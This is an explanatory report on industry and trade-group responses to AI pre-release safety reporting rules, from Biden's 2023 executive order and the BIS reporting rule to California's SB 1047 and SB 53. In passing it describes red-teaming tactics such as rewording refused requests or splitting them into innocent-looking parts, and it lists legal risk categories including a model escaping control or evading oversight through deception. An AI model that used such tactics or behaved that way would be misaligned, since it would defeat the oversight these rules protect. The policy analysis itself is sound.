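# How the AI industry responded to mandatory pre-release safety testing and reporting

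## What is mandatory pre-release safety reporting, and who speaks for the industry?

Mandatory pre-release safety reporting legally requires developers of the most capable AI models to disclose, by the time they release a model, how they checked it for serious dangers and what they found. People often use the phrase more loosely to cover stronger rules, under which a government itself tests the model or decides whether the public may have it. Governments began writing such rules in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. By December 2026, California had a reporting law in force, New York and Illinois had enacted their own, and the European Union had a broader one. Three proposals then before the US Congress would let federal officials block a release.

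AI companies have responded differently, and some have changed their positions. In 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and voluntary schemes from the Washington think tank CSIS. In June 2026, under government pressure, OpenAI released a new model first to a small group of vetted organisations, but said it did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE. A company can also support one kind of safety rule and oppose another.

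### Frontier models and how developers test them

The rules apply to frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines these as the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose models that take a great deal of data and computing to produce and can then power many different applications. The report's examples from March 2025 include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken. This makes the term awkward to use in a statute, which needs a threshold that stays fixed for a while.

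A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities or failing safeguards before release. Some evaluations score the model's answers to a fixed set of problems in virology or software security. Others give it access to a mock computer network and test whether it can break in. In red-teaming, which is less scripted, people or other models try to make the model do harmful things, perhaps by rewording a request it has refused or splitting the request into innocent-looking pieces, and they record what works. A model can score poorly on the fixed problems and still have safeguards that are easy to bypass, so developers usually want both capability tests and red-teaming.

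The laws cover different dangers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. CSIS notes that the European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

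SB 53 does not prescribe a single test. A large developer chooses its own danger thresholds, explains them and reports against them.

### Compute thresholds

Most of the American laws identify frontier models by a compute threshold, a legal cut-off based on the total number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Performing that many would take nearly four months on 25,000 AI chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second. Under SB 53, the total includes any later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

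The EU's heaviest duties begin at 10^25, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) above 10^26 and around fifteen between the two thresholds. By those estimates, the EU threshold covered about six times as many models as the American one. These are outside estimates, and developers have released new generations of models since.

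A compute threshold lets a developer work out before training whether the law will apply, but computing power is only a stand-in for danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want governments to be able to revise them or replace the measure altogether.

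Legislators have tried to address the problem in different ways. The EU can designate a smaller model by name. SB 53 imposes its fuller duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, while smaller companies past the compute threshold owe a basic release report and incident reports. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes further and proposes applying the rules to large developers as companies, not to particular models. The US executive order of June 2026 does not use compute at all. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their hacking ability. This benchmark measures the danger more directly than compute does, but developers cannot calculate the result in advance and outsiders cannot check it.

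### Four levels of duty

Suppose a developer called Larch earns well over $500 million a year, has trained a model above every threshold, and plans to release it on 1 March. Larch's obligations before that date depend on how strict the rule is.

The mildest rule requires Larch to publish a safety framework, a written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. Under SB 53 the framework must cover, among other things, the capabilities Larch watches for, the safeguards it applies when it finds them, its use of outside assessors, and how it protects the model's weights (the trained parameters) from theft. By the day of release Larch must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets. No official has to read any of this before Larch releases the model on 1 March. But Larch must follow its framework and faces civil penalties for violations.

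A stronger rule requires Larch to report test results to a government, including findings it would never publish. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters recounts in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. SB 53's reporting requirements are narrower. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months, and every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Under a reporting mandate alone, an official who read something alarming in Larch's file on 20 February could not postpone the release.

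Reports of this kind rest on the developer's own tests. If the rule gives government testers access, Larch hands over the model, or a connection to it, and officials run their own evaluations. In the United States, such access has so far been formally voluntary. The June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners". If those partners got Larch's model on 1 March, officials could have it from 30 January. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has separate testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

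An outside audit is similar, but a private firm takes the government's role and often has a narrower task. The auditor may check only whether Larch followed its framework, without testing the model.

Under an approval requirement, Larch no longer controls the release date. If the authority has not agreed by 1 March, Larch cannot release the model, and the authority can make its approval conditional on changes. China comes closest to this among the large AI powers. Its government holds "veto power" over which AI products its citizens can use, according to an opinion piece from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. A power to block is slightly weaker, because the release goes ahead unless an official intervenes.

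In practice, access can become approval. The June 2026 order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. But ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access, and OpenAI's limited release followed two weeks later. The left-leaning Center for American Progress concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check either claim against the review framework, which the administration had still not released in mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

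### The main measures, 2023 to 2026

The American laws that passed fall in the lower half of this scale. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those close to what companies already did became law. Legislators in California and New York, for instance, included mandatory outside evaluation in earlier versions of their bills but removed it from the final versions.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of a developer's compliance, according to the law firm summary *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to another firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

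The federal government, meanwhile, opted for pledges. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

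The proposals in Congress are much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification bodies and set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released.

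The table gives each measure's level of duty as written, whatever critics say about its operation.

| Date | Measure | Level of duty | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | China's rules for public generative AI services | Approval | In force | James Madison Institute |
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Report to government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Linklaters |
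| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Publish a framework (voluntary) | Remains a voluntary pledge | CSIS |
| June 2024 | EU AI Act | Evaluate models and report serious incidents to government | In force; a voluntary code fills in the detail | CSIS |
| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Publish and report, plus a shutdown capability | Governor Newsom vetoed it | CSIS |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Publish and report | In force since 1 January 2026 | DLA Piper |
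| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Publish and report incidents | Enacted | CSIS |
| June 2026 | US Executive Order 14409 | Government access (voluntary) | In effect | Federal Register |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Publish and report, with a yearly outside audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties begin 1 January 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | Internal controls and outside audit (voluntary) | Companies have until 31 December to hire auditors | Stan |
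| Late 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation, with a power to block | Proposed in the House | Hashim and colleagues |
| December 2026 | SAFE AI Act | Government access, with a power to block | House discussion draft | Hashim and colleagues |
| December 2026 | MONITOR Act | Approval | Proposed in the Senate | Hashim and colleagues |

### Who speaks for whom

The duties fall on a few developers of large models, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and also including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. But much of the lobbying comes from trade associations, which member companies fund to argue on their behalf. In *Our Story*, TechNet counts more than 100 member companies and advertises a lobbying programme in all 50 states as a benefit of membership. NetChoice represents internet businesses and often sues states over laws it opposes. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI)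 and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represent a broad range of technology companies, BSA represents makers of business software, and the US Chamber of Commerce represents companies of every kind. Most of the firms behind these groups will never train a frontier model. They buy AI or build products on top of it, so their concerns about a safety law may differ from OpenAI's.

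An association's letter is weak evidence of what any one member thinks. TechNet has announced both OpenAI and Anthropic as members, alongside companies in payments, pet care and autonomous trucking. Both developers backed the Illinois audit law, while Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, fought it as "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. This does not quite show a member defying its own association, since the group they are known to have joined is TechNet, but it does show that any claim that "the industry opposes this" needs checking against the position of each company and trade group.

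Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz have a stake because they own parts of many start-ups, which may fail under a rule that a large company could absorb. Open-source advocates defend open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Safety laws pose a practical problem for developers of these models, who cannot recall or supervise copies already on other people's machines. The AI Alliance, which advocates for open source, includes universities, start-ups, larger companies and nonprofits.

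Groups on the other side campaign for binding rules and sometimes help write them. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors.

Opponents of these rules, whoever they represent, mostly make one of three objections. The burden objection is that testing, paperwork and differing state requirements take up money and staff time out of proportion to any safety they add. The innovation objection is that reviews delay useful products and discourage experiments, especially by small companies and open-weight developers. The competitiveness objection is that rules binding American or European developers but not their Chinese rivals give those rivals the lead. President Trump voiced this fear when he put off signing an earlier version of the June 2026 order, as PBS reported in *Trump signs executive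 order*.

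## How did companies and trade groups respond to the first US federal reporting rule?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Chilson (2024) told Congress in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* that only two executive orders had been longer. Most of the order directed federal agencies on what to do about AI in health care, hiring, housing and many other areas, but Section 4.2 required developers to tell the Commerce Department which powerful models they were training and what they had found in their safety tests.

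### What section 4.2 required

The reporting duty applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showing an intent to. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), defines this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Examples include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model with the underlying ability met the definition even if it had safeguards, such as refusing every question about nerve agents.

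Nobody can measure such abilities in a model that does not exist yet, so the order set computing thresholds for Commerce to use until it wrote its own. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23. The order also required owners of computing clusters with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations a second to report each cluster's location and total computing power. At that speed, a cluster would pass 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

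Developers had to report more:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the model had performed in red-teaming, and what they had done about the results.

Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The law firm Covington's summary, *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), describes the section as requiring red-teaming as well as reporting. The wording was weaker than that, at least for this interim period, because a developer that had run no such tests had no results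 to report.

Section 4.2 did not mention release dates either, and it set no safety standard for models to meet. Larch, the imaginary developer, would have had to send in its results and could then have released its model whenever it liked. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, made the duty sound stricter in January 2024, when the administration began to implement it. He said in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2024) that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies "need to meet that bar".

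Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for the national defence, so he did not have to wait for Congress to pass an AI law. Presidents use the Act routinely, as Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) pointed out, and Donald Trump had used it during the pandemic to control exports of medical goods. Roll Call also described the order as codifying promises that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made to the White House that July, so much of it was familiar to those companies.

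### The first reactions

NetChoice condemned the order the same day in *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, where its general counsel, Carl Szabo, called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme". He argued that many existing regulations already governed AI and that new ones would keep competitors out of the market. He also warned that bureaucrats could shut down any investment in AI on a whim, although section 4.2 gave officials no power to stop anything.

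The US Chamber of Commerce was more measured. Tom Quaadman, who ran its technology centre, called the order "a step towards" the risk-based framework the Chamber wanted, according to Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order*. He liked its measures on skilled workers, technical standards and coordination between agencies. He worried that the short deadlines would leave little time for outside comment and lead to ill-informed rules. He also told agencies to respect the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's principle that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance.

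The big developers sounded even friendlier. Google said it was "confident" that its existing practices would fit the order's principles. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the order "another critical step forward", and Amazon promised to help its customers carry it out. These statements are weak evidence of support for mandatory reporting, because none of the companies mentioned it in the remarks Fox Business quoted. Chilson counted 136 separate tasks for agencies in the order, so a company could easily find other parts to praise. Google and Microsoft, which both sell to government, also brought up how AI could improve government services.

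Two weeks later the foundation of Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, started building a legal case. It used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, to ask why the administration had invoked emergency powers. In *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023), it said AI "is a reality, not an emergency". It objected that the order seemed to reach developers who had no contract with the government, and argued that if anyone was to regulate AI, it should be Congress.

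### Can a defence law require safety reports?

Neil Chilson set out the legal objection most fully, in testimony to a House subcommittee on 21 March 2024. He was a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission and ran AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies.

Chilson's argument starts from the purpose of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War so that the government could get the materials and services it needed to defend the country. Presidents typically use it to have manufacturers fill government orders first, and sometimes to pay for new capacity. Section 4.2 instead required private firms, some of which might never have dealt with the government, to hand over confidential documents, and it pushed federal testing standards onto products for ordinary customers. Chilson argued that a duty that begins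 above a certain model size, if anything, discourages production.

Chilson also argued that the Act is for emergencies and that there was no emergency, since AI had been improving for decades and the United States was ahead. The order described AI capabilities as advancing at a "rapid speed", which does not suggest a shortage. It also mentioned risks to national security, but he read the Act as covering only the risk that American industry might be unable to supply what defence and disaster recovery need. He also objected that the reporting was "ongoing", which meant the supposed emergency had no end.

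The last step in Chilson's argument was constitutional. Congress holds the power to make laws, and it then had 78 AI bills before it. Chilson argued that a president could not get around Congress just by citing a production statute, so section 4.2 was unauthorised regulation.

The order did not say which part of the Act it relied on. Chilson correctly guessed that it was section 705, which Commerce quoted in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). That section lets the president require reports from "any person" as needed to administer the Act, including to gather information for "industry studies" of whether American industry can support the national defence.

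If section 705 covers these reports, much of the objection fails. A study of an industry need not increase the industry's output, and "any person" includes companies without government contracts. The passage that Commerce quoted does not require an emergency, and Congress itself granted the power.

Commerce linked red-teaming to defence supply by arguing that makers of aircraft, tanks and signals-intelligence equipment already use AI and will need stronger models to stay competitive. It concluded that the government has to know who is building those models, whether they are reliable enough for work where an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable them. It also said the government has to prepare for adversaries who use such models to develop weapons.

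Chilson had partly anticipated this. He noted that Section 705 surveys usually help the government decide where to pay for more capacity, which nobody was proposing here. According to the proposed rule, most of the department's surveys cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and research. Companies also had no automatic duty to report under those earlier surveys, according to Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024), while the new rule would create one. Companies would have to file the results of biological-weapons tests every quarter with no end date, which is quite different from answering an ordinary industry survey.

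Commerce seems to have had the better case on the wording of the statute, because "any person" and "industry studies" are broad terms. Its case was weaker on the policy's purpose, because Buchanan had talked about the safety of products for the public, which is closer to Chilson's description of the policy than to Commerce's. Even some supporters wanted a firmer legal basis. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed the reports but urged Congress to authorise them explicitly.

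### From one survey to a quarterly rule

Commerce began collecting information before it had written any regulation. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. According to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the survey required companies to report "every time they train a new large language model" and share the safety results. BIS later called the survey a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

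The proposed rule, published on 11 September 2024, would have made the reporting permanent. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would email BIS if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would reply with questions on the topics the order had listed. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. Failure to report could lead to criminal prosecution, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq.

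BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them well resourced. It said the 10^26 threshold was still above "all or virtually all models in use", so the first reports would mostly have concerned models that companies were planning or training. BIS slightly narrowed the reporting duty for clusters by raising the minimum speed of the network connecting the machines from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. It asked in particular for comments on how often companies should report, how BIS should collect and store the information, and where the thresholds should be.

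### What the trade associations asked for

Three trade associations, the US Chamber, CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), wrote similar letters on 11 October, the last day for comments. None asked BIS to drop the rule or disputed the agency's power to issue it, although the Chamber had brought up the limits of agencies' authority a year earlier.

Companies and trade groups mainly asked to report less often. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for one report a year in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), explaining that each report would need work from lawyers and from the teams that run the computers, build the models, carry out the red-teaming and forecast customers' demand. CCIA (2024) would have accepted reports every six months or every year, with 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for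 the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) asked for the same reporting intervals. All three groups thought BIS had underestimated the hours involved.

This change would have determined whether officials heard about a model before its release. Suppose Larch decides in February to start a training run on 1 June. It finishes on 1 September, tests the model through the autumn and releases it on 1 December. Under the quarterly rule, BIS hears about the run on 15 April, before it starts. After Larch's October notice, BIS can ask for test results and have them by about mid-November. With reports each January and July, BIS learns of the model halfway through training, but probably sees few test results before the release. If Larch reports only in January, and its report still covers only the next six months, BIS first hears of the model six weeks after its release.

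Even under the quarterly rule, officials might not have received the results of a test that Larch ran in late November until the new year. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, saw a similar problem. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, it said it wanted companies to report important developments between the quarterly dates as well.

The associations also worried about leaks. The proposed rule already treated companies' answers as confidential business information under section 705, but all three associations wanted BIS either to state whether it would exempt the answers from Freedom of Information Act requests or to confirm that it would. SIIA objected in particular to email, because if a company emails an encrypted file and then the password, anyone who breaks into the inbox has both. The complaint seems fair, since the rule also covered how companies protect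 their models from theft. But BIS had specified email only for the initial notice and planned to give instructions for the detailed answers later.

CCIA and SIIA wanted everyone to count computing operations the same way, and both recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include frontier developers. The counting method can affect whether a training run near the threshold must be reported. AI training consists largely of steps that multiply two numbers and add a third, and the proposed rule counted each step as two operations. A developer that counted each step as one would calculate 0.75 × 10^26 operations for a run that the rule counted as 1.5 × 10^26, and would conclude that it did not have to report the run.

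SIIA's letter also gives some idea of what BIS had been asking companies. SIIA wanted the questions to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development or release and more on whether it had the right safeguards in place. It also cautioned BIS against overstating the role of outside evaluators, who in its view gave companies useful evidence about risk but were not usually in a position to judge whether a model was fit for release. These requests concerned substance as well as paperwork, since a company could give a general answer about safeguards without saying when it would stop.

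### Other responses to the proposed rule

Mozilla (2024), the nonprofit group behind the Firefox browser, supported the effort but asked how the rule would apply to open-source projects that have no clear owner. An American programmer might contribute in their spare time to a project that later crossed the threshold, without knowing who started it or what its other contributors planned. BIS's figures suggest that this was unlikely in 2024. Mozilla also asked what counted as a "planned" activity, because a start-up may have an idea but no money to carry it out. It wanted BIS to review the thresholds at least every six months, so that the rule would still cover only frontier AI as computing grew cheaper.

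Unlike the trade associations, Mozilla suggested that BIS ask for more information in some areas, including training data and the results of bias tests. It also wanted BIS to share what it learned about cyber threats with companies and open-source developers.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, agreed that the government should collect information about the industry. But Omaar (2024), writing for the center in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, argued that BIS was using the wrong trigger for reporting. Like Governor Newsom, she worried about small but dangerous models, so she proposed thresholds based on performance. She also proposed adjusting the duties for open-source models. However, a developer knows a model's performance only after training at least part of it, and BIS wanted to hear about plans six months ahead.

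Of these commenters, only Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked BIS to withdraw the whole rule. It repeated the argument about emergency powers and added that reporting would deter innovation and put proprietary information at risk. Safety groups wanted the rule to require more. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asked for fuller reports on red-teaming, a confidential channel for workers at the companies, and a registry to track large collections of chips.

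| Commenter | What it accepted | What it asked BIS to change |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Reporting once a year | Report annually; clarify whether companies must keep reporting the same cluster; guarantee confidentiality |
| CCIA | The aim of safe and reliable models; reporting once or twice a year | Allow 60 days for answers; let companies simply confirm that nothing has changed; consult them on the questionnaire |
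| SIIA | BIS's role in national security; reporting once or twice a year | Replace email with a secure system; collect less data; allow open-ended answers; align with European and other foreign rules |
| Mozilla | The rule's focus on frontier models | Explain how it applies to open-source projects; define "planned"; review thresholds every six months |
| Omaar | Government collection of data on the industry | Use performance thresholds; adjust the duties for open-source models |
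| Americans for Prosperity Foundation | Voluntary collaboration between government and companies | Withdraw the rule |
| Chaudhry | Quarterly reporting | Require more detail; add a channel for workers and a chip registry |

The three associations in the table, which spoke for companies that might have to file reports, negotiated over the rule's terms. The demand to scrap the rule came from an advocacy group that would never have to file. The associations' letters do not show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google each thought. A company that opposes a rule may still prefer to negotiate over it if it expects the rule to become law.

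### Revocation

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded Biden's order through Executive Order 14148. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the new order's title as "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". Comments on the proposed rule had closed 101 days before the rescission, but Commerce had not issued a final version, and the quarterly reporting schedule never took effect.

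The proposed rule refers to companies that had completed the January 2024 survey, so some companies did report under the order. That survey is the only known round of reporting under the order. BIS treated the answers as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies replied, how long it took them, or whether officials learned anything the companies had not already published.

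## Why did California's first safety bill fail and its second become law?

While the Commerce Department was working on its reporting rule, California's legislators were debating a much stronger bill. State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047) in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, the first frontier AI safety law in the country. The law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

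Newsom's stated reasons only partly explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. SB 53 kept the compute threshold, the feature of SB 1047 that he had criticised most, and left out most of what companies had opposed.

### How SB 1047 would have worked

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered one, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

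The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model committing serious crimes with little human oversight. Other harms of similar severity also counted. No harm counted if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

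Before training began, Larch would have had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down promptly, and adopt a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to explain how Larch would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether Larch had followed it. Larch would have published a redacted copy. The shutdown duty applied only to models and copies that Larch controlled, so it did not cover an open-weight model on somebody else's machine.

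The bill would have done much more than require reporting. Before releasing the model, Larch would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, Larch could not have released the model or even used it internally, except to train and evaluate it. No official would have had to approve the release, but the attorney general could have asked a court to stop it, and a judge could then have disagreed with Larch about what risk was reasonable.

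A senior executive would have had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of release and every year after that. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and Larch would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations.

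The largest penalties applied when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. If Larch had spent $200 million on that compute, it would have risked a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages. If Larch had failed to publish its protocol but nobody was in danger, the attorney general could have sought a court order but not this penalty.

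### What OpenAI, Meta and Google objected to

OpenAI objected to SB 1047 mainly because it was a state bill. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) supported the goal of safe development but wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models. It argued that weapons risks are a national security matter, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It thought states could usefully legislate on deepfakes and bias in hiring.

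OpenAI proposed no amendments. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the protocols and the new board only to say that federal agencies should handle such matters.

The strength of the argument depends on how likely federal action is. OpenAI cited President Biden's executive order and several bills in Congress. Wiener had told start-up founders that he had no confidence in Washington to act, and had pointed out that the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order. He was right. President Trump revoked the order five months after OpenAI cited it, and Congress went at least two years without acting and was still considering frontier safety proposals in December 2026.

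Meta made a more technical complaint. Rob Sherman, one of its senior privacy executives, told Wiener in June 2024 that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing the bill required, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He called the bill a mandate to meet standards that did not exist. Developers could still have complied, since the bill let them choose their own tests, but a court could later have found even the best tests they knew of inadequate. Meta also feared the bill would harm open-weight models, although Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* noted that Meta's largest Llama model of 2024 fell below the main threshold.

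Google predicted that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Its formal position was milder. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites a legislative analysis that listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and only IBM as fully opposed.

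### What investors and trade associations objected to

Investors made the harshest claims. In a letter circulated by Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains new companies, more than 130 start-up founders warned that software developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", The Markup reported. Wiener called the claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic, according to Transformer.

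The version of the bill then under debate did involve criminal law, because developers had to certify facts about their models under penalty of perjury. But a developer who honestly failed to foresee misuse would not have committed perjury, which requires a deliberate falsehood. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better argument in a letter of 2 August. It largely accepted Wiener's point about intent, but said that executives would have to swear to estimates of how likely and how severe various disasters were. It argued that they would protect themselves by listing every conceivable risk, so officials would learn little from the certificates. The final bill dropped the reference to perjury and required only a signed statement.

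Andreessen Horowitz also said the bill left confidential material open to public records requests. The final text exempted protocols and audit reports from such requests. The firm thought the bill was unconstitutional because it would burden interstate commerce and apply to developers with no connection to California. It also called the bill unnecessary because it is already illegal to make bioweapons or hack infrastructure. But existing laws punish the attacker, while SB 1047 dealt with what the developer had done to prevent the attack.

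Andreessen Horowitz's claims about start-ups were weaker. The firm called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because several young companies had raised more than that to pay for training. But the threshold applied to the cost of computing for one model, not to the money a company had raised, and the model also had to pass 10^26 operations. The firm's letter also listed three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations as a sign of how many the bill would soon cover, but that lower figure applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The firm considered it a "virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover a large number of start-ups. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates that put only three models above 10^26 operations, all from OpenAI and xAI.

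The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that asked Newsom to veto the bill. CalChamber (2024) agreed that regulation to promote AI safety was "critical", but said the bill demanded unrealistic guarantees and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". It also opposed the customer checks and the "kill switch". The complaint about liability does not fit the final text well, because that text required developers to take reasonable care, which is a test of fault.

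NetChoice (2024) and its co-signatories called the harms "theoretical" because nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. They thought the law should target misuse instead of development. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) warned of damage to innovation and American leadership. Chamber of Progress (2024) feared that the bill's lighter treatment of models built on existing ones would entrench the largest developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal work. Its comments on the federal rule a few weeks later suggest it could accept a duty to report, at least to the federal government.

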